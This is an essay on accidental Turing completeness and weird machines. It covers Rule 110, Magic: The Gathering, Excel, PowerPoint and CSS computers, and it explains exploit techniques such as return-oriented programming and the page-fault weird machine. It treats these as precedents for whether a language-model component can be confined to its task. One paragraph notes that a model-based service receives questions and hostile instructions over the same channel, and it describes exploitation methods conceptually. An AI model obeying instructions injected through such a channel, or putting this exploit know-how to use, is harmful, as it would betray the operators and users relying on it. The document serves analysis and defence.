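# Accidental Turing completeness and weird machines as precedents for unplanned capability in AI

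## Turing completeness, weird machines and the question they raise about AI

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Programming languages have this property by design. Some card games, spreadsheets and document formats have it by accident. Their designers wanted a game or a page layout, and other people later found ways to make the same rules run arbitrary programs. A related phenomenon in computer security is the weird machine, an unplanned computer that appears inside a program when crafted input puts the program into a state its author never intended. Both are relevant to artificial intelligence because a large language model can also do far more than any one product needs. A firm that wants an answering service for parcel deliveries may build it on a model that can also write software. The older cases offer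 some evidence, of uneven quality, about whether anyone can restrict such a component to its intended task.

### Turing machines and simulation

Turing completeness is defined by comparison with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The machine has a tape divided into squares with one symbol on each, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of current state and scanned symbol, a fixed table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the table is a function δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q, where Q is the set of states and Σ the set of symbols.

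The encyclopedia's adding machine, which needs only four states and a halt, shows how little machinery a calculation can take. It represents a number n as n + 1 ones in a row, so 3 is 1111 and 4 is 11111, with a single 0 between the two blocks. To add them, the machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right until it meets the 0, changes it to a 1, then returns to the left end and erases another 1. Eight ones remain, which represent 7. The machine just writes and erases marks, which counts as addition only under a convention for writing the inputs and reading the result. Every proof of Turing completeness relies on such a convention.

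A Turing machine's table of instructions is finite, so a person can write it out as a string of symbols and put that string on another machine's tape. Turing described a universal machine, a single fixed machine that takes such a description and an input and does whatever the described machine would have done. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, traces the theory behind the stored-program computer to this treatment of programs as data. It also makes programs and data hard to keep apart, because nothing in a string of symbols marks it as one or the other, and its role depends on the machine that receives it.

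Mathematicians have since proposed many other models of computation. According to *Turing Machines*, a set of Harvey Mudd College course notes, all have turned out to be as powerful as Turing machines or, in rare cases, weaker. The Church–Turing thesis generalises from this record that no realistic model of computation will be more powerful. It remains a thesis because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic".

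The usual way to prove that a new system is Turing-complete is to show that it can simulate a universal machine. The prover finds a way to encode the machine's whole configuration (tape, head position and state) in the new system, so that the system's own rules turn the encoding of each configuration into the encoding of the next. Because a universal machine can run any program, this one simulation shows that the new system can too. The simulation can also be indirect, because if A simulates B and B simulates a universal machine, then A is universal too.

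### Rule 110

A good example, because the rule fits on one line, is a cellular automaton called Rule 110. Picture an endless row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. All cells update at the same moment, and the new value of each depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a complete rule is a list of eight outputs, and 2⁸ = 256 such rules exist. This is number 110:

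| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 110 gets its name from the bottom line, 01101110, which is the binary form of 110. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays the same.

Start with a single 1 in a row of 0s and watch a window of five cells:

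| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00010 |
| 1 | 00110 |
| 2 | 01110 |
| 3 | 11010 |

In the first step, the third cell is at the centre of the pattern 001, so it turns to 1. The fourth, at the centre of 010, stays 1, and the fifth, at the centre of 100, stays 0. The second step adds another 1 on the left, making the block 111. The table maps 111 to 0, so the third step opens a hole in the middle of the block, while the left edge grows by another cell. Over many more steps, the holes and edges interact in ways that are hard to predict.

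Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal, and Matthew Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004). Cook used a simpler kind of computer as an intermediate step instead of building a Turing machine directly out of cells.

At each step, a tag system removes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and adds to the back a string that depends only on the first symbol removed. The cyclic variant, which came out of Cook's proof, has a fixed list of strings and moves one place along the list at every step, returning to the start when it reaches the end. It removes the front symbol and appends the current entry of the list if that symbol was a 1, or nothing if it was a 0. For example, with the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11, the string runs 11, 1101, 101110, 0111010, 111010 and so on (*Computability and Tiling Problems*,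 2023). Tag systems can simulate Turing machines and cyclic tag systems can simulate tag systems, so both are universal.

The remaining step was to encode a cyclic tag system in the row of cells. In Rule 110, certain small patterns, called gliders, drift across a repeating background and change one another when they collide. Cook put the string in the centre of the row. A repeating pattern on the right repeatedly sends in the entries of the list, and another on the left sends in gliders that fix the accepted entries onto the end of the string. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) later gave an explicit compiler that turns any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row. Rule 110 itself never stops, so Cook had to define a sign of halting. The bits 01101001101000 appear in the row if and only if the original machine halts.

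The proof requires an unbounded row that starts with those two repeating patterns extending forever on either side. According to *Rule 110*, an entry in Esolang, a wiki on unusual programming languages, nobody knows whether Rule 110 is universal when it starts from a finite pattern. The construction also doesn't work for every cyclic tag system. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) restates the result only for an "admissible" class, and Cook advises that every list entry have a length divisible by six, since otherwise the gliders can miss their targets. Padding fixes this, and the admissible class includes a universal system. The computation therefore depends on a very carefully prepared row as well as the rule, and a random row would compute nothing anyone could identify.

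Cook's original construction also took exponentially more time than the machine it simulated. It is difficult to track which symbols are adjacent in a tag system, so the older constructions had to write numbers as long runs of marks, which slowed the simulation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the simulation time to polynomial in 2006.

This suggests distinguishing a component's expressiveness from its programmability. Expressiveness is the range of functions it can compute given the right input, and programmability is how easily someone can find the input that makes it compute a chosen function. Rule 110 has always been as expressive as a system can be, but it was close to unprogrammable until Cook worked out how to compute with its gliders, more than a decade after Wolfram's conjecture. After that, a short program could translate a chosen computation into an input for Rule 110.

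Wolfram, in his book published online by Wolfram Science, took Rule 110 as a sign that the threshold for universality is "remarkably easy to reach". *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of accidental cases, goes further and argues that it is difficult to write a useful system that does *not* cross it. I would not rely heavily on either claim.

Of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, only Rule 110 and close relatives such as its mirror image have been proven Turing complete. A catalogue of Turing-complete systems also omits those where people looked for Turing completeness and didn't find it.

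### Why finite devices still get the name

Turing gave his machine an endless tape so that no function would count as uncomputable merely because the machine ran out of room. As a result, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some functions that are computable in this sense would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. No physical device has an endless tape. A laptop has a fixed number of bits and therefore a fixed number of possible states, so in strict theory it is a finite-state machine, like a vending machine.

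By convention, people call a device with finite memory Turing-complete if memory is all it lacks, meaning that the same rules would still work if it had more. A machine with n bits of memory and no further input must either stop within 2ⁿ steps or repeat an earlier state and loop forever, so in principle one could find out which by waiting. But 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so for most purposes it is more useful to describe the machine as having an endless tape.

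The label "Turing complete" doesn't indicate how much room a system gives a computation, and the catalogued cases differ widely. SVG, a format for line drawings, allows a slow encoding of Rule 110, and SVG files can grow without limit. JPEG XL, a format for photographs, can run Rule 110 from a file of about fifty bytes, but it splits pictures into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide so that a computer can decode them in parallel, which severely limits any computation inside them. Two standard Unix commands, one that finds directories and one that creates them, can together run Rule 110 up to a width the user sets beforehand. Someone worried about safety would want to know these limits and the speed, because a small bounded computation can do damage, while an unbounded one that runs exponentially slowly may never finish anything.

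### What no general method can decide

Universality limits what anyone can find out about programs. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program eventually stops on any given input. No such procedure exists. If there were one, called H, it could be used to write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when run on its own text. D loops forever if H returns "stops" and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H returns about it, so H is wrong. Turing's 1936 paper contains a closely related result, that no machine can decide for every machine whether it will ever print a given symbol.

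Rice's theorem extends the limit from stopping to almost everything else a user might care about. It covers properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output the program gives for each input and on which inputs it gives none. Such a property is trivial if every program has it or none does. For any non-trivial property of this kind, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has it.

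The proof shows that any such method would solve the halting problem. Let P be the property, and assume that a program that never answers lacks P (if it has P, use "not P" instead). Choose a program g that has P. Given any program M and input x, write a new program that first runs M on x, discards the result, and then behaves like g. If M stops on x, the new program computes the same function as g and so has P. If M runs forever, the new program never answers and so lacks P. A method for deciding P would therefore decide whether M stops on x.

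Engineers can still verify individual programs, because the theorem covers only methods that must work for *every* program. They can write a program with the proof in mind. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) mentions the best-known example, the correctness proofs for the operating-system kernel seL4. A checking tool may also give no answer in hard cases, or accept only programs in a restricted language where the question is decidable. The theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes, so it doesn't cover whether a program stops within a thousand steps, which anyone can find out by running it for that long.

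In practice, static analysers, which check a program without running it, often fail for reasons other than undecidability. In *Exploitation and state machines*, a talk given under the name Halvar Flake, Dullien (2011) reduced a real security bug to a single 60-line function and reported that no static analyser could tell the broken version from the repaired one. These tools keep a record of possible values and merge records where two paths through the program meet. Suppose the program is in mode 00 with a pointer between 0 and 4 on one path, and in mode 01 with the pointer between 0 and 2 on the other. The merged record then allows mode 01 with the pointer at 4, which can never happen. Every pass through a loop adds more impossible combinations, and the analyser loses too much detail to give a useful answer.

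### Weird machines

The same talk describes ordinary software in terms of states. A computer's hardware could be in an enormous number of them, but a programmer who writes a mail reader defines a small set of valid states and the permitted steps between them, which together form the intended machine. If a bug then lets some input corrupt the memory, the computer enters a weird state, one that matches nothing in the programmer's design. The program's code keeps processing input anyway, turning one weird state into another. Most of these steps end in a crash. Dullien compares this to a normal processor, where most of the possible instructions at any given moment would also cause a crash. An attacker who learns which inputs have usable effects can string them together into a program for a computer that nobody planned.

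Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?* dates the term "weird machine" to a 2009 talk, and Dullien credits Sergey Bratus, a Dartmouth researcher, with coining it. Bratus used the term at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, in December 2010. His slides, *Hacking & Computer Science*, included the line "One intended machine, endless weird machines". Dullien gave his own talk in April 2011. He claimed no originality and called the underlying ideas folklore among exploit writers that somebody ought to write down. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson came to the subject from formal language theory. In their view, the part of a program that checks whether input is valid is itself a small computer, and problems begin when it is too weak for the language it has to recognise. Sassaman, Bratus and Patterson (2011) described a weird machine as a programmable environment more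 powerful than anyone intended or expected. Dullien did not supply a formal definition until 2017.

Bratus and colleagues argue that a working exploit is a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people believed impossible, and anyone can check it by running the exploit. Failing to find an exploit does not prove that none exists. Dullien called it hard to establish that a given bug is harmless, because one would have to trace the crash back to its cause and then explore everything that could follow from there. This asymmetry applies well beyond security. For example, one can prove that a system is Turing complete by using it to simulate another system known to be Turing complete, but failing to find such a simulation does not prove that it isn't.

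Beliefs about what a system can compute also go out of date. Bratus and colleagues recall the Good Times hoax, a chain letter that warned of an e-mail able to harm whoever read it. Experts laughed, and they were right about the mail programs of the time, because e-mail was plain text and could not do that. Within a few years, mail programs were displaying web pages and running active content, and "do not open messages from strangers" had become reasonable advice.

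Many writers, including the catalogue's author, now use "weird machine" for any unplanned computer inside a system. This looser use blurs a practical difference in how the computation can be removed. Repairing a memory bug removes the weird machine that depends on it. But a drawing that runs Rule 110 corrupts nothing, and the program that displays it is following the format's published rules, so removing the computation would require changing the format.

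### From programs to AI components

Researchers at Dartmouth College who work on language-theoretic security, the school that grew out of Sassaman and Patterson's work, base trust in a computer on which computations it provably can and cannot perform. That standard is demanding and perhaps not always the right one. A component with unlimited expressiveness can still have little authority, meaning the ability to read, change or send things outside itself. For example, a drawing that computes prime numbers can only put pixels on a screen.

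Users of a parcel service built on a language model can type whatever they like, and the same channel carries the questions the model should answer and any instructions it should ignore. Engineers may also connect the model to customer records or a payment system. Because the service converses in ordinary language, it is hard to write a specification that states what the model should and should not do for every input. Eric Drexler's case for building AI as a collection of specialised services depends on an answer to the question of what keeps a component to its intended service when it can compute far more than that service needs.

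## Ordinary tools and games proved able to compute anything

A system's ordinary rules can allow unplanned computation even when the system has no fault. The most fully worked-out case is Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which two players build decks from a pool of over 20,000 cards and attack each other with creatures and spells. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built a universal Turing machine out of these cards in a normal two-player game. The rules force every move, and the first player wins if and only if the program on the machine's tape stops.

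### The machine inside Magic

The starting point was a very small universal machine that Yurii Rogozhin published in 1996. It has two states and 18 symbols, so its instruction table has 36 entries. A short table helps because each entry has to become a card in play.

The tape was harder, because Magic has no board and its rules don't place cards next to one another. Churchill and colleagues used the strength of creatures to record position instead. Every creature has two numbers, power and toughness, written as 3/3 or 5/5, and it dies if its toughness falls to zero. Each square of the tape is represented by a creature token, which is a marker for a creature that has no card of its own. The token under the machine's head is 2/2. A green 3/3 token represents the square just to its left, a green 4/4 represents the next one along, and white tokens mark the squares to the right in the same way.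 The creature's type gives the symbol, from Aetherborn for symbol 1 to Sliver for symbol 18. A green 5/5 Aetherborn therefore represents symbol 1 three squares to the left of the head.

The construction builds its table of instructions from cards whose text already works as a conditional. One card, Rotlung Reanimator, creates a black 2/2 Zombie whenever a Cleric dies. Other Magic cards let a player permanently change the creature types and colours in a card's text. With Cleric changed to Aetherborn, Zombie to Sliver and black to white, the Reanimator creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. This encodes the first entry in Rogozhin's table, which says to write symbol 18 and move left on reading symbol 1. The new token's colour gives the direction, white for left and green for right.

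One step of the computation takes three spells, which the first player, Alice, casts on separate turns:

1. Infest takes two points from every creature until the end of the turn. On the tape this kills only the 2/2 token under the head. Its death triggers the one card that matches its type, and that card creates a new 2/2 token in its place.
2. Cleansing Beam deals two damage to every creature that shares a colour with the new token. A card called Vigor turns damage into growth, so these creatures each gain two points.
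3. Soul Snuffers permanently takes one point from every creature.

Suppose the head reads an Aetherborn with a Basilisk on its left and an Elf on its right. Infest kills the Aetherborn and a white Sliver replaces it. The other two spells then move the tape:

| Token | After Infest's turn | After Cleansing Beam | After Soul Snuffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Basilisk | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/2 |
| New white Sliver | 2/2 | 4/4 | 3/3 |
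| White Elf | 3/3 | 5/5 | 4/4 |

The Basilisk is now the 2/2 token, so the head has moved one square to the left. The Sliver has become the first square on the right.

Rogozhin's machine has two states. Each needs its own set of 18 cards, and only one set may respond at a time. Under a Magic rule called phasing, a card drops out of the game on one of its controller's turns and comes back on the next. The construction gives all 36 cards phasing, timed so that one set is absent while the other is present. A normal step lasts four turns for each player, and because four is even, the same set is present at the next reading. Seven of the 36 cards also change the machine's state. They create a token that is "tapped", meaning turned sideways, which triggers another card that removes one spell from the sequence. The step then lasts three turns, so the other set is present at the next reading.

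The tape can also grow. A special token marks each end, and when the head reaches one, other cards create a new marker one square further out and put a blank square where the old one was.

### Why nobody can always predict the winner

Alex Churchill had designed an earlier version in 2012, for four players. It relied on cards with optional effects, so any player who declined one could stop the computation or change what was computed. The 2019 version uses only compulsory effects. Alice begins each turn with one card in her hand, and a card called Wild Evocation makes her cast it. The used card goes to the bottom of her deck and she draws the next, so the spells repeat in a fixed order. Her only land stays tapped, so she has no mana to cast anything else. Her opponent, Bob, has no cards in his hand or deck, and neither player can attack. Cleansing Beam normally lets its caster choose a target,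 but other cards protect every creature except the right one.

To halt, the machine uses a fourth spell, Coalition Victory, which wins the game for a player who controls every basic type of land and a creature of each colour. Alice has all of this except a blue creature. The table's halting entry creates a blue Assassin under her control, so the next Coalition Victory ends the game. If the program never halts, the game goes on forever, and under Magic's rules an unbreakable loop is a draw.

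No method can correctly predict the result of every Magic position, even among positions where neither player has a decision left to make. Many individual positions are easy to predict, but a method that worked for every position would also solve the halting problem, which no method can do. Someone could write any program onto the tape of creatures, apply the method and learn whether the program halts.

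The proof covers a single arrangement of a few dozen different cards. Churchill and colleagues conjecture that a computer could always work out the next position from the current one and a legal move, but they see no way to prove this without going through all 20,000 cards. So although the publisher wrote down the game's basic mechanics in full, nobody has established all their properties.

### Two hundred and fifty years to add one and one

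With the right draw, a player could set up the machine on the first turn of a tournament game using a legal 60-card deck, but even simple addition would take too long to play out. Jan Biel compiled small programs for the machine in stages, going from an ordinary Turing machine to a tag system, then to Rogozhin's machine and finally to Magic cards. *A Programming Language Embedded in Magic* (Howe and Churchill, 2024) reports that a program to add 2 and 3 needed a tape of over 40 million symbols, and that no simulation could establish how long it would take. An optimised program for 1 + 1 did finish, after 3,958,876,878 cycles in which each player took a turn, or about 250 years at one second a turn. The answer then had to be found by counting the Myr tokens among hundreds of Aetherborn.

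Howe and Churchill replaced this with a machine that people can program. They use twelve kinds of land card as symbols, three cards make an instruction, and the game generally carries out one instruction per cycle of turns. It has instructions to add, multiply, compare, jump and ask a player for a number. Working out 10 cubed takes five of Alice's turns and four of Bob's, and finding the prime factors of 120 takes 57 cycles. The deck grows to 360 cards. One of their sample programs looks for a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. If the program finds a loop that avoids 1, Bob wins. The players have no choices left at that point, but nobody knows who wins because the conjecture is unproven.

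Both machines are universal, so the redesign did not expand the range of functions that Magic can compute from a suitable starting position, but it made Magic much easier to program. It came within five years of a construction that could barely compute 1 + 1, so the first proof was a poor guide to how practical a later one could be.

Howe and Churchill thought that Magic might be the only widely played tabletop game that could support such a machine. The game would have to allow unlimited actions and an unlimited supply of some resource. It would also need ways to restrict what players can do and to make one action force another. Most games fail because they limit actions or resources. Chess on a normal board, for example, has a finite number of positions.

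*Riftbound is Turing Complete* (Dalaklis and Fields, 2026) has since shown the same for a second trading card game, under weaker conditions. Riftbound reached American shops in October 2025 and has just under 1,000 cards, a twentieth of Magic's pool. The machine described in the paper can run any transition table with seven states and four symbols, which is enough for a universal machine. The player prepares for five turns, then builds and runs the machine within the sixth.

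Moves in Riftbound are not forced as they are in Magic, so the player follows a chosen strategy. Dalaklis and Fields assume an opponent who scores at a particular pace and leaves the player's cards alone, and they require that the strategy depend only on the state of the game. Otherwise, a player could adopt the rule "work out whether this program halts, and concede if it does", and any game that allows conceding would count as undecidable, even though the player did all the computing in their head. They prove that no method can always determine whether a strategy that meets this condition will win the game in a single turn. This is a real result about Riftbound, but it is weaker than the one for Magic because a player can abandon the strategy at any moment.

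### A spreadsheet with one formula

Spreadsheets take far less ingenuity. Fill row 1 with 0s and 1s, type the following into cell B2, and copy it across and down:

=IF(AND(A1,B1,C1),0,IF(OR(B1,C1),1,0))

The formula gives 0 if all three cells above it (left, centre and right) hold 1. Otherwise it gives 1 if the centre or right cell holds 1, and 0 if neither does. This is Rule 110, which Cook proved universal. Excel shifts the cell references when it copies a formula, so C2 uses B1, C1 and D1, and row 3 uses row 2. Each row is one step of the automaton.

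A reader can try it by putting 00010 in cells B1 to F1 and a 0 in every cell of columns A and G. The 0s matter because Excel's AND skips empty cells. Rows 2 to 4 then show 00110, 01110 and 11010. In row 5 the pattern would spread into column A, but the fixed 0 there blocks it, so a longer run needs a wider sheet.

Whether this makes Excel's formulas Turing-complete depends on how strictly one applies the term. Felienne Hermans, a computer scientist, had built a Turing machine in Excel the same way, using a new row for each step. Microsoft Research objects that her machine can't take more steps than the sheet has rows, so it does not strictly establish Turing completeness. The same objection applies to the copied formula, because an Excel sheet has 1,048,576 rows and Rule 110 stops at the last one. This limit is tighter than a laptop's finite memory, since a laptop can still loop forever.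 But anyone willing to imagine a laptop with more memory could also imagine a sheet with more rows, and *Turing Completeness*, course notes from Old Dominion University, says only that the formula language "can be argued" to qualify.

Microsoft deliberately removed the doubt about whether Excel's formula language could compute anything when it announced LAMBDA in December 2020. LAMBDA lets users define their own functions in that language. If someone gives the name PYTHAGORAS to a formula that takes X and Y and returns the square root of X² + Y², then PYTHAGORAS(3,4) returns 5. More importantly, such a function can call itself. For example, a function can reverse a word by taking off its first letter, calling itself to reverse the rest, and putting the letter at the end. Excel's built-in functions could not do that before, so users had to write it in a separate scripting language.

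A function that can call itself has no fixed number of steps, unlike the copied formula. Microsoft Research presented LAMBDA as part of a long project with the Excel team to turn formulas into a full programming language, and the feature reached all versions of Excel in February 2022, according to Microsoft Research's *Calc Intelligence*. Excel's Turing completeness is therefore only partly accidental. People had built an automaton in a tool meant for adding up columns, but Microsoft deliberately made Excel unambiguously Turing complete by adding LAMBDA.

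### Animations and style sheets

Tom Wildenhain presented a Turing machine made entirely of PowerPoint animations at SIGBOVIK 2017, a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University. It reads its program from simulated punched cards and runs very slowly, according to Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017). The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI, Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024) counts 1,600 animations and 700 shapes in it. In 2020 Wildenhain presented a way to translate C programs into slides, this time using logic gates. He released the video on 1 April, but Hackaday's *Compiling C To PowerPoint* (2020) judged that it looked workable, if unwieldy.

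PowerPoint can start an animation when someone clicks a particular shape, which Microsoft's *Creating Animation Sequences in PowerPoint 2002 and PowerPoint 2003 (Part 1)* calls the trigger shape. Wildenhain's original machine runs only while a person keeps clicking whichever trigger shape is active, and each click advances it. The person makes no decisions, so a mechanical finger could do the clicking instead.

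The same question applied to CSS, the language that sets the fonts, colours and layout of web pages. Early constructions ran Rule 110 in CSS as long as somebody kept clicking the mouse, and a later design needed a person to hold the pointer over the page. In February 2026 Lyra Rebane published *x86CSS*, which needs neither. It imitates the 8086, an Intel processor from the 1970s, well enough to run C programs translated by an ordinary compiler. An animation in the style sheet serves as the clock. The page also contains a short script that can drive the clock, but Rebane included it only for speed and stability, and the processor still runs with scripts switched off.

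The CSS computer has only 1.5 kB of memory by default, omits some instructions and gets others slightly wrong. TechSpot, a technology news site, called it "partially functional". It runs only in Chromium-based browsers such as Chrome because it relies on recent additions to CSS, including a conditional called if() and functions that page authors can define. Those additions make the result less surprising than it first sounds. They also mean that a judgement about what CSS can compute applies to one version of the language, and a browser update may make it wrong.

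### Type systems

Some programming languages contain a second language by accident. Before a program runs, a compiler checks its types, which describe what kind of data each part handles. C++ has a feature called templates, which lets a programmer write a routine once, such as one that sorts a list, and have the compiler produce a version for each type of data. But a template can also take a number, and it can refer to itself. Suppose a template F is defined so that F(N) is N × F(N − 1) and F(0) is 1. To work out F(4), the compiler has to work out F(3), then F(2), and so on down to F(0), and it arrives at 24 before the program starts. With enough such definitions, the compiler can carry out any computation. Types in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, can also choose between alternatives and refer to themselves. This means that checking a program might never end, so compilers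 limit how deep the self-reference can go and report an error when a program exceeds that limit.

### What the constructions have in common

All of these systems have ways to act differently on different data, store a result that can change, and go on to another step.

| System | Conditional | Memory | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Cards that respond to one creature type | Creature tokens | The cycle of turns |
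| Rule 110 in a spreadsheet | IF | The row above | The copied formula |
| LAMBDA | IF | Values passed to the function | A function that calls itself |
| C++ templates | The special case | Values passed to the template | A template that refers to itself |
| x86CSS | if() and style queries | 1.5 kB by default | An animation |

Instead of erasing and refilling the same memory, a system can write a new copy with different contents at each step. This works just as well, provided that there is always room for another copy. Spreadsheets and templates both work this way, since a spreadsheet formula never overwrites the row above and a template never changes its own N.

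JPEG XL, a photograph format that splits pictures into separate squares, can compute only until a square runs out of room. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* tentatively reports that a square is at most 1,024 pixels wide. If so, and if each row of pixels is one step of Rule 110, a square has room for about a thousand steps on about a thousand cells. The conditional still works after that, but the computation can't continue, and a larger file doesn't help because it only adds more separate squares. Nobody chose the size of the squares for security, but it limits the computation more tightly than Excel's million rows do.

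Addition and multiplication on whole numbers are enough for Turing completeness, but addition alone is not. No amount of extra memory would make up for the lack of multiplication.

### How much the catalogue can prove

Gwern Branwen argues in *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* that it is hard to keep useful systems from being Turing-complete. This is plausible because users want to define abbreviations, fill in templates, search and replace text, or make one cell depend on its neighbours. Each of these features supplies a conditional and a changeable memory, and users can often apply it again to its own output. That may already be enough to implement a tag system or a cellular automaton.

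The catalogue classes a system as accidental if it turned out to be Turing-complete without its designers intending it, which excludes languages deliberately made minimal. Accidental cases are also surprising if Branwen did not expect them, an openly personal standard. Mail-server settings and wiki templates are not classed as surprising, because tools of that sort "almost always" turn out to be Turing-complete. Most games aren't either, since many contain a scripting language. PowerPoint, Magic and CSS are in a half-accepted group of systems that need a user to drive them, although the 2019 construction and Rebane's processor have since answered that objection for Magic and CSS.

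This makes the catalogue an unusual sample, because even among successes it overrepresents the unlikely ones. It gives only a few examples of the ordinary tools that would best support the general claim, and no count of how many tools anyone examined. Estimating how common accidental Turing completeness is would require a list of systems drawn up in advance, with a verdict on each, and nobody seems to have made one. The catalogue does include some open cases, such as fonts, whose rules for substituting one letter shape for another look a lot like a tag system. Some font software prevents those rules from acting on their own results, and some sets a maximum depth, so whether fonts are Turing complete may depend on the program.

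Tabletop games come closest to a fair sample, and they count against Branwen's claim. Churchill and colleagues cite a 2009 book in which Erik Demaine and Robert Hearn observe that almost every game people really play is trivially decidable, since it has to end. Before Magic, no real game was known to be undecidable. When Dalaklis and Fields proved Riftbound Turing complete, Magic was the only other trading card game they knew of with such a proof. Branwen's claim therefore looks much stronger for configurable software, where users supply their own rules, than for systems in general.

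Failed attempts are rarely recorded, and the few that were suggest how misleading the record can be. Magic had only an incomplete construction for seven years. Riftbound players found an error in the first version of that proof. Langton's ant, an automaton that follows two rules on a grid, was proved universal only after 14 years. Anyone who took the lack of a proof in those years as a sign of safety would have been wrong, and other systems may be in the same position now.

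A finished construction is much firmer evidence, but it proves only that a suitable input exists. That input may be very hard to find, as a Magic deck that adds numbers was, and it may take centuries to run. The result may also be harmless if the component has little authority. For example, the Magic machine can win a card game, and Rebane's processor can change how a web page looks.

The main harm a computation can do without any authority is to run forever. Automated testing showed that the text replacement rules in OpenBSD's version of roff, a document formatting program, could by themselves cause an infinite loop. That could tie up a machine that formats documents for strangers. To do more, an attacker usually needs a bug as well. The compression operations in the JBIG2 image format can be assembled into a computer, but the people who used the format to break into dissidents' phones also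 needed a memory bug.

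## Exploits built from a program's own parts

People built a computer out of Magic cards for fun, but attackers have a practical reason to build computers out of other people's software. Operating systems now make it hard to run code that arrives from outside, so attackers use the code already there. Hackers and academics developed most of the techniques in public, and a company that sells spyware to governments later built such a computer to break into phones.

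### Return-oriented programming

In the classic form of attack, a program copies its input into a space too small for it. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, which may include a return address, the program's record of where to continue when the current routine ends. The attacker puts machine code in the input and replaces the return address with the location of that code. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, splits the attack into two tasks, diverting the program from its normal course and then making it do what the attacker wants.

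Defenders made the second task harder with a policy called W⊕X, under which a region of memory can be writable or executable, but not both at once. Input is stored in writable memory, so the processor won't run it. AMD and Intel added support for the policy to their processors, and Microsoft adopted it in Windows XP Service Pack 2.

Attackers turned to code that was already in memory, especially the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. They could make a program call the library's functions one after another. Security engineers considered this a weaker attack, because the sequence of calls couldn't branch or loop and the library's maintainers could remove the most dangerous functions.

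Shacham showed that neither limit holds. He used fragments of code only two or three instructions long, each ending in a return instruction. A return takes the next address from the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its return addresses, and continues from there. An attacker who controls the stack can fill it with a list of fragment addresses, so that each fragment's return starts the next fragment. For example, fragments that load a number, add two numbers and store the result can be listed in that order to perform an addition that appears nowhere in the original program. Other fragments change the position in the list, which gives the attacker branches and loops. The list then works as a program, with the fragments as its instruction set. Shacham called this return-oriented programming.

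Nobody deliberately wrote many of these fragments. Instructions on Intel's x86 processors vary in length, and nothing marks where one begins. Shacham compares x86 code to English printed without spaces or punctuation, where a reader can find "dress" inside "address" and "head" inside "the address". A processor that starts reading one byte late often reads a different but valid series of instructions. This can't happen on a MIPS processor, where every instruction is 32 bits long and starts at a multiple of 32 bits.

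Shacham tested the idea on one version of the GNU C library. His search program found thousands of usable fragments, and he needed only a few to move data, do arithmetic and logic, branch, and call the operating system. The program tried to skip fragments the compiler had put there on purpose, so a real attacker would have more to choose from. Removing functions from the library doesn't stop the attack, because it never calls one. A compiler could place instructions so that the unintended ones disappear, but Shacham expected this to hinder the attack without necessarily preventing it, since enough fragments might remain at the ends of ordinary functions.

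From this he conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code contains enough fragments for arbitrary computation. One library can't establish that, and the conjecture doesn't specify how large is sufficient. *Return-Oriented Programming*, a later paper by Shacham and colleagues, supports the conjecture by extending the technique to SPARC, a very different processor, and describes it as Turing-complete. SPARC instructions all have the same length and so can't conceal other instructions, which shows that hidden instructions help the attacker but aren't necessary.

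Both papers assume that the attacker has already gained control of the stack, usually through a memory error. Without that control, the attacker can't chain the library fragments together. W⊕X worked as specified, since no new code ran. The mistake was to assume that blocking new code would also block new computations.

The idea of building exploits from a program's own code had been public for years when Shacham showed how to do it systematically. According to Bratus and colleagues, even the classic attack relied on the target's own code to copy the input and jump to the new address. In 1997 a hacker known as Solar Designer used a whole library routine, so he no longer needed to supply code. Tim Newsham chained several calls together in 2000, and within half a year Gerardo Richarte described how to write almost any program this way.

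### Computing without completing an instruction

Return-oriented programming still runs ordinary instructions, so a record of every instruction executed would show the computation. *The Page-Fault Weird Machine* (2013), by Bangert, Bratus and colleagues, describes a computer that executes no instructions and would leave that record empty.

The processor translates the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations, using tables that the operating system maintains. If a table has no valid entry for an address, the processor raises a page fault. It saves some information about what happened and starts a routine the operating system provides for such cases. Bangert and colleagues set up the tables so that the address of this routine was invalid. The processor then faults while trying to start the routine, faults again, and never completes an instruction.

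On each fault, however, the processor still stores its registers in memory, loads new ones, and tries to write an error code, which lowers a stored number by a fixed amount. With suitable tables, these side effects amount to a computer with a single instruction. It takes a number from one memory cell, subtracts one, stores the result in a cell, and moves on to the next instruction. If the number was already zero, it stores zero and goes to a different instruction. The branch works because a zero leaves the processor with no valid place to write the error code, which raises another kind of fault with its own entry in the tables.

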